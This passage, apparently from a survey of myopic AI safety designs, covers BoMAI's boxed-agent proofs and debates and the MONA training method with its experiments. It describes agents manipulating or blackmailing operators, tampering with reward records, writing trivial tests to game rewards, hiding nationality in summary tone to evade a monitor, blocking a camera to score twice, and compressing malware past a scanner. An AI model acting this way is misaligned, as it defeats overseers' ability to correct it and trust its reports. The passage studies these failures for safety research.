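The bound can be very large. It is 2 × 10¹³ if the true environment and the mentor's policy each start with a weight of one in a million, the entropy is 20, and η is 1. The theorem would then allow the mentor to lead trillions of episodes before BoMAI took over.

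Once BoMAI expects to learn almost nothing from the mentor, it must already predict accurately what would happen if the mentor chose the actions. It also comes to predict the results of its own policy, because it keeps observing them. Suppose the mentor would earn a reward of 7 in an episode and both predictions are accurate to within 0.1. BoMAI then predicts a reward of at least 6.9 for the mentor's policy. Because BoMAI chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward, its own policy also has a predicted reward of at least 6.9 and earns at least 6.8.

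The comparison with the mentor starts from whatever situation BoMAI is in. If an earlier episode has ruined the operator's judgement or destroyed the building, BoMAI only has to match the reward the mentor could earn from there. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to do far better than any person, because nobody learns everything they could from what they observe. In their example, an operator supplies data about cancer, and BoMAI might propose groundbreaking research even if the mentor knew little about the subject. They present this as speculation, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

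### A reward that could change after the episode

The sealed room makes outside power useless to BoMAI, but BoMAI also has to believe this. Cohen and colleagues found that accurate predictions don't guarantee that it will. The computer has recorded the episode's rewards in its memory by the time the door opens, but somebody could change that memory later.

A world-model could treat the reward as the number that the operator enters (the operator model) or as the number that the computer's memory ends up holding (the memory model). If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models predict every past reward correctly, so the agent can't learn from those rewards which model is right. The same problem arises with Cohen's magic box, where the reward might come from the display or from what the camera sees.

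An agent that plans with the memory model has a reason to trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, the operator starts a process that overwrites the memory with full reward. A short horizon doesn't remove this reason, because in the memory model, overwriting the memory changes the current episode's reward. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a causal diagram with no path from the outside world to the agent's reward isn't enough to make the agent behave well. The agent acts on its own model, which may contain a path that the diagram lacks.

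### Penalising memory

Their solution is to make models like the memory model less probable from the start. Each world-model is a program with two work tapes, which serve as its memory. One is unlimited, but the program can move along it only between episodes. During an episode, the program has to work with the other tape, which has a fixed number of cells, ℓ. The prior weight of a model is proportional to

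$$\beta^{\ell},$$

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose.

The operator model can keep the outside world frozen during an episode and compute what happened there once the episode is over, so during the episode it needs only enough cells to keep track of the room. The memory model has to produce the rewards during the episode, so it needs extra cells to compute in advance what the operator will do after leaving and how this will affect the computer.

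Suppose the operator model needs 1,000 cells, the memory model needs 1,020, and they are otherwise equally probable. The memory model then starts out about a million times less probable than the operator model if β = 0.5, and 10²⁰ times less probable if β = 0.1. This ratio stays the same as long as both models make the same predictions.

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode correspond to some feature of the real world that doesn't depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in that episode. They prove that the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The proof has three parts:

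- BoMAI's chosen model eventually becomes as accurate as we like about what actually happens.
- If β is small enough, the chosen model eventually uses no more memory than a perfectly accurate model, with a probability close to 1.
- By assumption, every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than a perfectly accurate one.

An accurate model that uses no more memory than the true one must therefore be benign. An agent with a benign model expects no benefit from gaining outside power, which is what Cohen and colleagues mean by "unambitious".

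Some chance of failure remains for any β. If the true model starts with 1,000 times the combined weight of all the models that use more memory, the chance that BoMAI keeps returning to those models is less than 1 in 1,000. Nobody knows how small β must be to give the true model that much weight, because the answer depends on the true model.

A smaller β gives a stronger safety guarantee, but it may also make learning much slower. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the weight of a 1,000-cell model by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The bound on how often the mentor has to lead grows by roughly the same factor, because the true environment's weight is in the bound's denominator. Both theorems still hold with the smaller β.

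### Is the assumption about memory true?

The proof of unambitiousness depends on what Cohen and colleagues call the Space Requirements Assumption, which is that accurate models need more memory if they aren't benign. An accurate model has to represent the room anyway, so also representing part of the outside world should take more space. But the assumption has to hold for every accurate model that isn't benign, so it would fail if even one could save a few memory cells by describing the room slightly less precisely and use them for a crude picture of the outside world. The assumption rules this out once the required accuracy is high enough.

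To test the general idea, Cohen and colleagues looked at ten tasks on the public leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated environments for reinforcement learning. For each task, they took the smallest neural network used by any agent that performed above the median. They measured memory by the width of the network's widest hidden layer, and the environment's size by the number of variables describing its state. The networks were generally wider for larger environments. The width was 8 for a pendulum with 3 variables, 64 for a lunar lander with 8, and 400 for a walking robot with 24.

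This is weak evidence. A harder version of the walking task also has 24 variables, but its smallest good network was four times as wide, so width depends on difficulty as well as the number of variables. The networks were also built to choose good actions, which may take much less memory than predicting everything that happens. Cohen and colleagues say they don't claim to have settled the question and mainly want to show that researchers can test the assumption. They suggest comparing environments in which one contains the other, which would be closer to a room inside a world.

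### How the prior changed

The first version of the design penalised computing time instead of memory. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that a model could avoid this penalty by computing its predictions in advance and storing them in a table. He estimated that such models would beat a straightforward simulation of physics for far more episodes than could ever take place. The theorem would still be true, but it could not be used to predict how the agent behaves in practice.

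Cohen agreed that the problem was serious, and by February 2020 he and his co-authors had replaced the prior with the one that penalises memory. Under this prior, a table that the model consults during an episode has to fit on the limited tape, and each cell it uses lowers the model's prior probability. The change also made two older assumptions and an "amnesia antechamber" for the operator unnecessary.

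Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, closed another gap. A program can store information in its internal states as well as on its tape, and doubling the number of states is equivalent to adding one memory cell. The 2021 prior therefore counts

$$\ell+\log_2 S$$

cells, where *S* is the number of states. A program with 100 cells and 1,024 states counts as 110 cells. The 2021 paper also proves that this prior has finite entropy, as the theorem about human-level reward requires. The assumption about memory remained an assumption, and the evidence for it was the same ten tasks.

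### Influence on the operator

The operator and the reward are both in the room, so BoMAI still has a reason to influence the operator during the episode. It gains from a convincing answer whether or not the answer is correct. A one-step agent can gain from flattery in the same way, but BoMAI has a whole episode to persuade the operator.

Wei Dai, another commenter on the forum post, gives an example in which this leads to a harmful answer. An operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If BoMAI correctly answers "yes" at the first of 10 steps, the operator leaves, and BoMAI gets a reward of at most 1. If it answers "no", the operator may stay and give a total reward as high as 10. Dai suggests letting the operator enter one total reward at any time, which would remove the gain from keeping them in the room, but the operator would still have to judge the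 answer before leaving.

Another commenter argues that a sufficiently capable BoMAI will manipulate the operator whenever it expects less than full reward, so the design would never solve a problem harder than manipulating a person. Cohen expects manipulation to be harder than most tasks. If it turns out to be easy, he would add a second person who watches the operator and can cancel the episode's reward. He thinks people can safely experiment this way because a manipulated operator is not a catastrophe.

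The commenter replies that easy manipulation may be what makes the design safe. If BoMAI can get full reward by talking to the operator, it has no reason to try anything harder. If the designers make the operator harder to influence, another route may become easier, such as using the computer's own circuits to affect the world. Cohen answers that safety comes from the sealed room, not from an easily influenced operator, and he accepts that the design isn't safe if the room leaks.

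Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously than deception. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage in the outside world unless the operator gives it full reward, and it would have no reason to call off the threat, because it doesn't care what happens there. They point out that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This works if the operator knows what to avoid, but an operator whom BoMAI has misled might carry out the harmful act thinking it was harmless.

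### Behaviour before the limit

The theorem implies that BoMAI is probably unambitious from some episode onwards, but it doesn't identify that episode. Before then, BoMAI may plan with a model in which outside power is useful.

Cohen and colleagues argue informally that this is unlikely to be dangerous. BoMAI can quickly learn that its reward stops when the door opens, especially if the mentor demonstrates this several times. It never observes the outside world directly, so learning to plan effectively there should take much longer. By the time it could make dangerous plans, it should already believe that they would earn it no reward.

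This argument is not sufficient under the memory model, which also predicts a reward of 0 for the steps after the door opens but gives the agent a reason to change the record later. BoMAI therefore needs the memory penalty to take effect early as well, but the theorem guarantees this only in the limit.

Christiano also questions whether the first version of the design needed its special protections, including the amnesia antechamber, against models like the memory model. If BoMAI acts on a false belief that tampering will increase its reward, the result counts against the model that predicted it. BoMAI can therefore make this mistake only a finite number of times, so Christiano thinks the theorem probably holds without those protections. Cohen replies that he wanted a proof that doesn't depend on the agent trying dangerous plans and finding that they fail. Christiano isn't convinced that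 the first version achieves this even with the amnesia, because many other things similar to memory could cause trouble. Both assume that no irreversible event happens before the limit, though such events are what a safety design most needs to prevent.

Dai and Christiano raise the possibility that the most probable model early on might be a program that simulates intelligent beings. These beings would predict BoMAI's observations accurately to gain influence over it, then change their predictions to suit their own aims. Cohen estimated a chance of about one in five that such models would dominate at some point under the original prior, and conceded that this was very high. He thinks that using only the most probable model helps, because several such models can't combine their weights as they could in AIXI's mixture.

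### Tasks that take longer than an episode

The operator has to decide on the reward before leaving the room, which rules out any task whose success becomes clear only later. Cohen suggests sending in a cancer researcher to ask for a research proposal. The researcher tests it outside, learns why it fails, and returns for another episode with better judgement, which makes them harder to fool. BoMAI gains no reward from these later results.

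In a later episode, the operator can also ask BoMAI for the best argument against an earlier proposal. Dai objects that this argument is also designed to sound good, so the operator needs a counterargument to it, and then a reply to the counterargument. If each claim could face three objections, four rounds would produce 81 lines of argument. Longer episodes would leave more time for checking, but Dai thinks that if an episode is long enough, the best strategy is more than 90% likely to be something like hypnosis.

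The 2021 paper proposes two variants that aim for correct answers instead of convincing ones. One puts two agents in the room to debate a yes-or-no question. One agent wins if the operator decides on "yes", the other wins if the operator decides on "no", and both lose if the door opens early. This design adapts "AI safety via debate", an earlier proposal that assumes false arguments are hard to defend against an intelligent opponent. Without the room, either debater would have a reason to seek power outside and use it to settle the debate in its own favour.

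The other variant replaces reward with a test of what the operator has learned. At the end of the episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and enters a probability *c* that it will happen. BoMAI's score is log *c* if the event happens and log(1 − *c*) if it doesn't. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 scores −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it doesn't, while 0.5 scores −0.69 in either case. BoMAI therefore scores higher when it gives the operator information that improves the prediction.

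The outcome becomes known only after the episode, so BoMAI would normally have a reason to influence it. Cohen and colleagues prevent this by having BoMAI predict the record of outcomes as though its actions couldn't affect that record. This assumption is false, since the operator may act on what BoMAI says, but it removes the reason to rig the outcome. The variant may also answer the wrong question. In an early version of the idea, Cohen noticed that an agent asked about cures for cancer might talk about economics instead, if that would improve the operator's predictions more.

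### What happens after the door opens

BoMAI would take rewards in later episodes into account if it could make deals with itself across episodes. A commenter asks whether BoMAI in episode 117 might trade rewards with BoMAI in episodes 116 and 118. Cohen answers that BoMAI is a causal decision theorist, so it would not make the trade, like the one-step agent with the button that reduces the next step's reward.

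Even without such deals, BoMAI's output can have large effects outside the room, because the operator remembers it and may act on it. These effects are the only reason to run the system, but BoMAI has no incentive to make them either harmful or safe. A plan for wind farms could earn full reward inside the room and have serious side effects years later, when they can no longer change BoMAI's reward for that episode.

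Dai is most concerned about the ideas BoMAI might give the operator. The easiest way to get full reward may be to convince the operator of a worldview in which BoMAI deserves it, or to give a series of answers that feel deeply insightful. The operator might then want to spread these ideas, which could do lasting damage even though BoMAI never aimed for that. Cohen thinks something as surprising as human extinction is unlikely to happen when no agent is trying to cause it, but he agrees that nobody can rule out such side effects.

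They also disagree about what to do after an operator has been manipulated. Cohen would adjust the design and try again. Dai warns that blocking one form of manipulation after another gives BoMAI more chances to find one that has catastrophic effects outside the room. He thinks it would be safer to stop after the first case and switch to an entirely different design.

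## One-step objectives in trained systems

AIXI, the one-step agent and BoMAI all choose actions by calculating with an explicit objective. Neural networks are instead trained with reward, which makes well-rewarded actions more likely. In this kind of training, a one-step objective is a rule about which rewards can reinforce an action.

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in January 2025, trains systems on a one-step objective. It adds an overseer's opinion of an action's later usefulness to the action's immediate reward. What actually happens after the action has no effect on how strongly the method reinforces it.

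### Where the agent's foresight comes from

At step *i*, ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the first of these expressions, while MONA trains it to maximise the second:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r_j\Big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad r^I_i+r^A_i$$

Here *T* is the last step of the task, $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is the overseer's approval. To apply this to a neural network, Farquhar and colleagues cut each recorded run into single steps and train on each one as if it were a complete task. The training algorithm then has no later reward to pass back to earlier actions.

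Without approval, this is the one-step agent's objective, and the robot with the nearly empty battery would deliver its parcel and stop. Adding approval makes the robot recharge if the overseer values a full battery at more than the reward of 1 it could earn by delivering. MONA therefore resembles a one-step planner such as Self-AIXI, but its estimate of later reward comes from the overseer rather than from the agent's own predictions.

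This difference matters when a plan works for reasons the overseer doesn't see. In the robot example, with γ = 0.9, the robot can work, prepare to seize its reward channel, or flatter its rater. Suppose the overseer sees nothing special about any of these actions and expects the robot to return to honest work afterwards, which would be worth 5.4.

| Action | Immediate reward | Later reward in fact | Approval | Total under ordinary training | Total under MONA |
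|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.6 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Prepare | 0 | 9.0 | 5.4 | 9.0 | 5.4 |
| Flatter | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 6.2 |

Ordinary training reinforces preparing, because it leads to the most reward. MONA doesn't reinforce it, even though the overseer hasn't recognised the takeover, because it is enough that the overseer sees no benefit in preparing. But MONA does reinforce flattery, because the overseer doesn't foresee the collapse in the robot's score. The robot would work honestly if the overseer lowered the approval for flattery below 5.2.

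### Easy tests for easy code

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in environments where a plan of two or more steps could earn reward dishonestly. Two of the environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and gave both training methods the same reward at each step. The methods differed only in whether the reward for the second step could reinforce the first step.

In the coding environment, the model reads a programming problem and writes ten tests for it, then writes code to pass those tests. Another language model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but is not told to check whether they cover the whole problem. The reward for the code is the share of the model's own tests that it passes, minus 0.002 for each character. The model trained on 649 problems, with another 500 for evaluation. It was already good at coding, so Farquhar and colleagues told it to act as a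 bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

The model can cheat by writing tests that are correct but very easy to pass. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model did this on a list-sorting problem. It wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. This code was eight characters shorter than code that sorts the list, which reduced its penalties by 0.016. The model later settled on code that always returned a fixed value. The MONA model called Python's sorting function.

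Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times. Ordinary training produced a higher measured reward than MONA, but its code did badly on high-quality tests that neither model had trained on, and MONA's code did better.

Filan (2025) interviewed David Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, and questioned why MONA worked here. Easy tests are also correct, so a rater that checked only correctness would give them full marks. Training with MONA would then not favour better tests, and the outcome would depend on what the model happened to write first. Lindner replied that the rater probably favoured comprehensive tests without being told to, as a human rater might. He said the team hadn't run the experiment with a reward for correctness alone.

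Both methods used the same rater, so the rater's preferences can't explain why their results differed. Those preferences may still explain why MONA's tests were good. The experiment shows that MONA removes the pressure to write easy tests, but a model that wrote easy tests from the start might keep doing so unless the rater scored them low.

### Nationality in a loan summary

In the loan environment, the model summarised a fictional application, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the applications so that the "correct" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time. The model was supposed to ignore nationality, and a monitor deducted up to 1 from its reward for any hint of nationality in the summary.

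A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one earned −1. The best strategy that ignored nationality therefore averaged 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while a model that secretly passed nationality from one step to the next could average 1.

| Result over five runs | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | Nearly all | About 70% |
| Monitor's penalty after training | Below 0.002 | Below 0.002 |
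| Performance after a change of nationality in the application | Much worse | Unchanged |

The model given ordinary training encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the model wrote favorably of her "very low debt-to-income ratio". When only her nationality was changed, to English, it wrote a warning about her "very little disposable income".

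This result shows that ordinary training can teach a model to pass information covertly, but not that the monitor's penalty taught it to be covert. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. The model still left nationality out and encoded it in the tone. The researchers suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

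### Blocking the camera

Camera Dropbox is a small grid world that requires longer plans. The agent should push one box into a hole, for a reward of 1. A camera watches the hole and ends the task when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with one box, it can then push both boxes into the hole for a reward of 2. Each step subtracts 0.01 and the task lasts at most 50 steps, so the second box always adds more reward than the extra steps take away.

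In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) took the neural-network results that Farquhar and colleagues had released and calculated how often each behaviour occurred at the end of training.

| Behaviour | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the camera and scores twice | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Pushes in one box, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Fails | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Heath didn't repeat the neural-network training behind these figures, so they aren't an independent replication. He did rerun a simpler version of the experiment, which calculates the best action for each grid state without a neural network.

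MONA had a very good overseer in this environment. Farquhar and colleagues computed a policy that solved the task as intended, then set the approval for each action according to how well that policy could continue from there. They also added random noise to the approval. With noisier approval, the agent had to count more future steps to solve the task reliably, but even with a lot of noise, it performed well at some horizons without blocking the camera. With no approval, it needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all.

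The agent might have avoided the hack because it never discovered it. To check, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA from a network that always blocked the camera. The network unlearned this behaviour and learned the intended one in about as many steps as a network that started from scratch. They also found that when the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, it could take more future steps into account without learning to cheat. Designers of a real system wouldn't know how long the shortest hack is, so they would have to guess cautiously.

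Another environment could not show whether MONA prevents collusion, because ordinary training produced no lasting collusion. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents did try to coordinate, for example by signalling their limits through their opening bids, but under both ordinary training and MONA they settled on bidding up to their limits.

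### When approval depends on results

In the robot example, MONA would reinforce the takeover if the overseer judged actions by watching their results, even though this seems more accurate than guessing them. After seeing how much reward followed from preparing, the overseer would raise its approval of that action from 5.4 to 9.

Farquhar and colleagues found the same problem in the loan environment. They gave each summary to a copy of the model that wasn't learning, let the copy make the loan decision, and used the result as approval for the summary. The model again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the tone influenced the copy's decisions.

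Ordinary training seems to have gone through a similar stage. Early on, the model's biased summaries worked about as well on an unchanging copy as on the model itself, so writing the summary was enough for the hack. Later, the model became better than the copy at reading its own hints, so the hack combined two steps, writing the hints and reading them.

Approval can depend on results to different degrees. Farquhar and colleagues rank six methods, roughly from safest to least safe:

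| How the overseer decides on approval | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | Rejects plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Rejects plans the overseer can't understand |
| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may expect a hack to succeed and value it highly |
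| Finishes the task and measures the result | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulation | Reinforces any hack that works in the simulation |
| Lets the agent finish the task for real | Reinforces the same hacks as ordinary training |

They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases and used it in the two main experiments with language models. They left measuring how quickly safety declines further down the list to later work.

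### Manipulation within one step

MONA does nothing to discourage a hack that succeeds in a single step. In the coding environment, the model sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. Good tests in the first step didn't prevent this. Farquhar and colleagues relied on the penalty for long code to remove the incentive for this hack.

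Lindner told Filan that he expects multi-step hacks to be more severe and much harder to fix. An agent with ten steps has more ways to deceive an overseer than an agent with one. It can also gradually move into situations that people don't understand, where they are more likely to trust the measured reward over their own judgement. This argument supports MONA only if designers can keep each step small enough for an overseer to judge.

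Filan also raised Richard Ngo's 2020 argument against myopic training. It resembles the propaganda novel example, except that the overseer sees only the first paragraph and has to imagine the rest. If the overseer imagines a successful book and misses the propaganda, the agent gets approval for starting a harmful long-term plan. MONA limits the agent to plans that look good to the overseer, but doesn't correct the overseer's mistakes about which plans are good. The overseer can therefore approve each of the many steps in a plan that looks good for the wrong reasons.

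### How a myopic learner can come to invest in its future

MONA works only if later reward cannot feed back into training. In 2020, Krueger and colleagues showed that it can, even when a learning algorithm has a discount factor of 0. They studied learners that change their own future inputs. For example, a news recommender can improve its predictions by learning what users like or by making users easier to predict.

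Their main test, a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action, has the same structure as the button that costs the next step. The agent can't see what it did last time, and its reward at each step is:

| | Defected last time | Cooperated last time |
|---|---|---|
| Defect now | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Cooperate now | −1 | 0 |

Defecting, which corresponds to pressing the button, adds 1/2 to the current reward and takes 1 from the next. A properly myopic agent always defects, and the agents almost always did when trained with a simple learning algorithm and a discount factor of 0.

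Krueger and colleagues then added an outer training loop called population-based training. It runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the top fifth. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The learners still had a discount factor of 0, but they now often cooperated, particularly in large populations with frequent replacement.

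An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, while one that always defects gets −1/2. The outer loop compares the agents' results and copies the more successful ones, so it can favour cooperation even though no agent's own learning rule does. It favoured cooperation even when it compared rewards from just one step, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated at the previous step too, and its current reward includes the benefit.

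To separate these explanations, Krueger and colleagues tried a different outer loop, which maximised the total reward over an interval. Cooperation then appeared only with intervals longer than one step. Optimising over a longer period can therefore undo the myopia by itself.

The failures mentioned in the discussion of the button came from Q-learning without any outer loop. With a discount factor of 0, Q-learning estimates the average immediate reward of each action. An agent that starts defecting gets 1/2 once and −1/2 from then on, so the average for defecting can fall as low as the average for cooperating. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time, and in longer tests this continued for 50,000 steps. This happened only when Krueger and colleagues started the agent with an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and set its previous action to "cooperate".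 Otherwise, the agent always learned to defect.

They repeated the test with a system that predicts two random numbers, both with an average of 0. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, its expected squared error on that number rises by more than 0.25, but the other number becomes easier to predict next time. Ordinary training produced predictions near 0, but learners trained with the outer loop often predicted more than 0.5, increasing their current error to make their next task easier.

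Their remedy, "context swapping", moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. A learner that cooperates then helps whichever learner arrives next, so cooperating gives it no advantage over the others. Context swapping brought cooperation close to the level seen without an outer loop, though it still reached 20% with ten learners and replacement after every step. In the Q-learning test, no agent learned to cooperate most of the time.

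Context swapping didn't help in a more realistic simulation, where 20 recommenders offered ten types of article to ten types of user. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in similar ones, and users who disliked the recommendations came back less often. The outer loop improved accuracy faster, but it also caused larger changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. With context swapping, recommenders moved between copies of the environment that soon contained different users, so they had trouble learning what users liked.

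A developer could unintentionally add an outer loop to MONA. For example, the developer might train several agents with MONA, keep the one that earns the most reward over whole tasks, and start the next round from it. Selecting agents this way would take later reward into account, even though each agent's training ignores it.

### A myopic objective can produce a system that plans

A system can plan ahead even if its training objective is myopic and nothing else selects for long-term results. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to language models, which are trained to predict only the next piece of text but still write coherent paragraphs. The models learn short patterns from text written by people who were planning, and these patterns combine into text that looks planned.

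The theoretical one-step agent behaves exactly as its objective specifies, but Turner argues that a trained network may pursue something other than reward. If it does, its goals could include distant outcomes.

In their post *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, Farquhar and colleagues describe two ways a MONA-trained agent could still carry out a long-term hack. It might stumble into one because each step happens to look best to the overseer. Or it might reason about its own goals and choose an action that commits its future self to them. MONA does not reward this, but agents that perform well at their tasks might also be inclined to reason this way. Developers might even encourage such reasoning by giving a model a stable character with its own aims.

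A commenter on the post compares the agent at successive steps to generations in an economic model. Each generation cares only about its own welfare but may still try to constrain later ones. Farquhar and colleagues reply that they hope there will be little such conflict, because the overseer encourages every step to serve the same long-term plan. They accept that it could happen with a bad enough overseer.

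MONA's experiments can't show whether a trained system is myopic. One-step training can remove a habit, as it did for the network that stopped blocking the camera, but that was a small network in a grid world, with no general knowledge and no ability to reason about its training. A more capable model with long-term aims could earn approval at every training step by behaving as the overseer wants, and then act differently once it had an opportunity that never came up in training.

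### How much capability one-step training gives up

The clearest example of what MONA could lose is AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only afterwards how good it was. An overseer would have given it little approval, so Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be very unlikely to learn it. They accept that MONA will earn less measured reward than ordinary training almost by definition, because it doesn't maximise total reward.

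The MONA paper argues that approval can supply the missing foresight, and supports this with two theorems. If the approval for each action equals the reward that would follow under the best possible policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. This follows from the Bellman equation, with the overseer's approval in place of the value of the next state. If the approval instead equals the reward that would follow under an expert's policy, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert from every state, because it can always choose the expert's action and chooses a different one only if that action has a higher score.

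Perfect approval would also bring back manipulation, because the theorem about optimal policies concerns the reward the environment delivers, including any from hacking. In the robot example, perfectly accurate approval for preparing is 9, so the robot would prepare. MONA is safer than ordinary training only because the overseer's estimates leave out rewards the overseer doesn't foresee or want. To keep the capability without the hacking, the overseer needs to foresee the benefits of good plans without giving credit for reward from bad ones.

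In practice, an overseer can put a lot of effort into these estimates. The agent can explain why its action is useful, though this gives it a chance to mislead. If a judgement is for training and the agent doesn't have to wait for it, a team of researchers can spend weeks on it. Judging a plan is often easier than inventing one, so an agent may learn to find actions that the overseer can recognise as good but wouldn't have thought of.

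Another commenter on the post doubts that this would work for an agent that operates a computer, because the agent might learn actions that only look good to its judges. The reply gives the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer may approve a click on the menu instead of the booking page, but can then approve going back and clicking the right link, so the agent would be somewhat inefficient but still useful. This is plausible for tasks in which mistakes are visible and reversible, but designers need MONA least for those tasks.

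A third commenter asks whether it would be simpler to let the overseer choose the actions. Farquhar and colleagues answer that their agents' true performance rose during MONA training in both language-model environments, so the agents learned more than an unchanged copy of themselves could have provided. The coding result is weaker evidence for this, because the researchers had instructed the agent, but not its rater, to perform badly. The rewards also included information that didn't come from the overseer, such as whether the code passed its tests.

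In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA yet, because they thought serious multi-step hacking was still rare and developers could detect and correct it. That judgement may need revisiting. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents involved in a break-in during a test seemed to focus mainly on how the test's scorer worked.

Monitoring can also become less reliable if developers train against it. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that has to make money and starts sending ransomware. The developers penalise the agent whenever a scanner catches the malicious code. Ordinary training could then teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. MONA wouldn't reinforce the compression, because the overseer would see no reason to prefer compressed code.

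Heath tested what happens when the overseer has to learn what to approve. In his version of Camera Dropbox, one simple statistical model estimates the probability that an action belongs to the intended behaviour, and another estimates the probability that it belongs to the hack. The difference between the two estimates serves as the approval. Frequent hacking did not return in any of the configurations he tried. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera to score twice, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for MONA with perfect approval.

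These results don't yet show that learned approval is safe or that it reduces capability so much. Heath's best run had 1,536 training steps, while the original experiments had about a million. He also ran most configurations only once. As he points out, an agent that fails at almost everything has no opportunity to hack. With longer training, it might learn the task or learn to block the camera.
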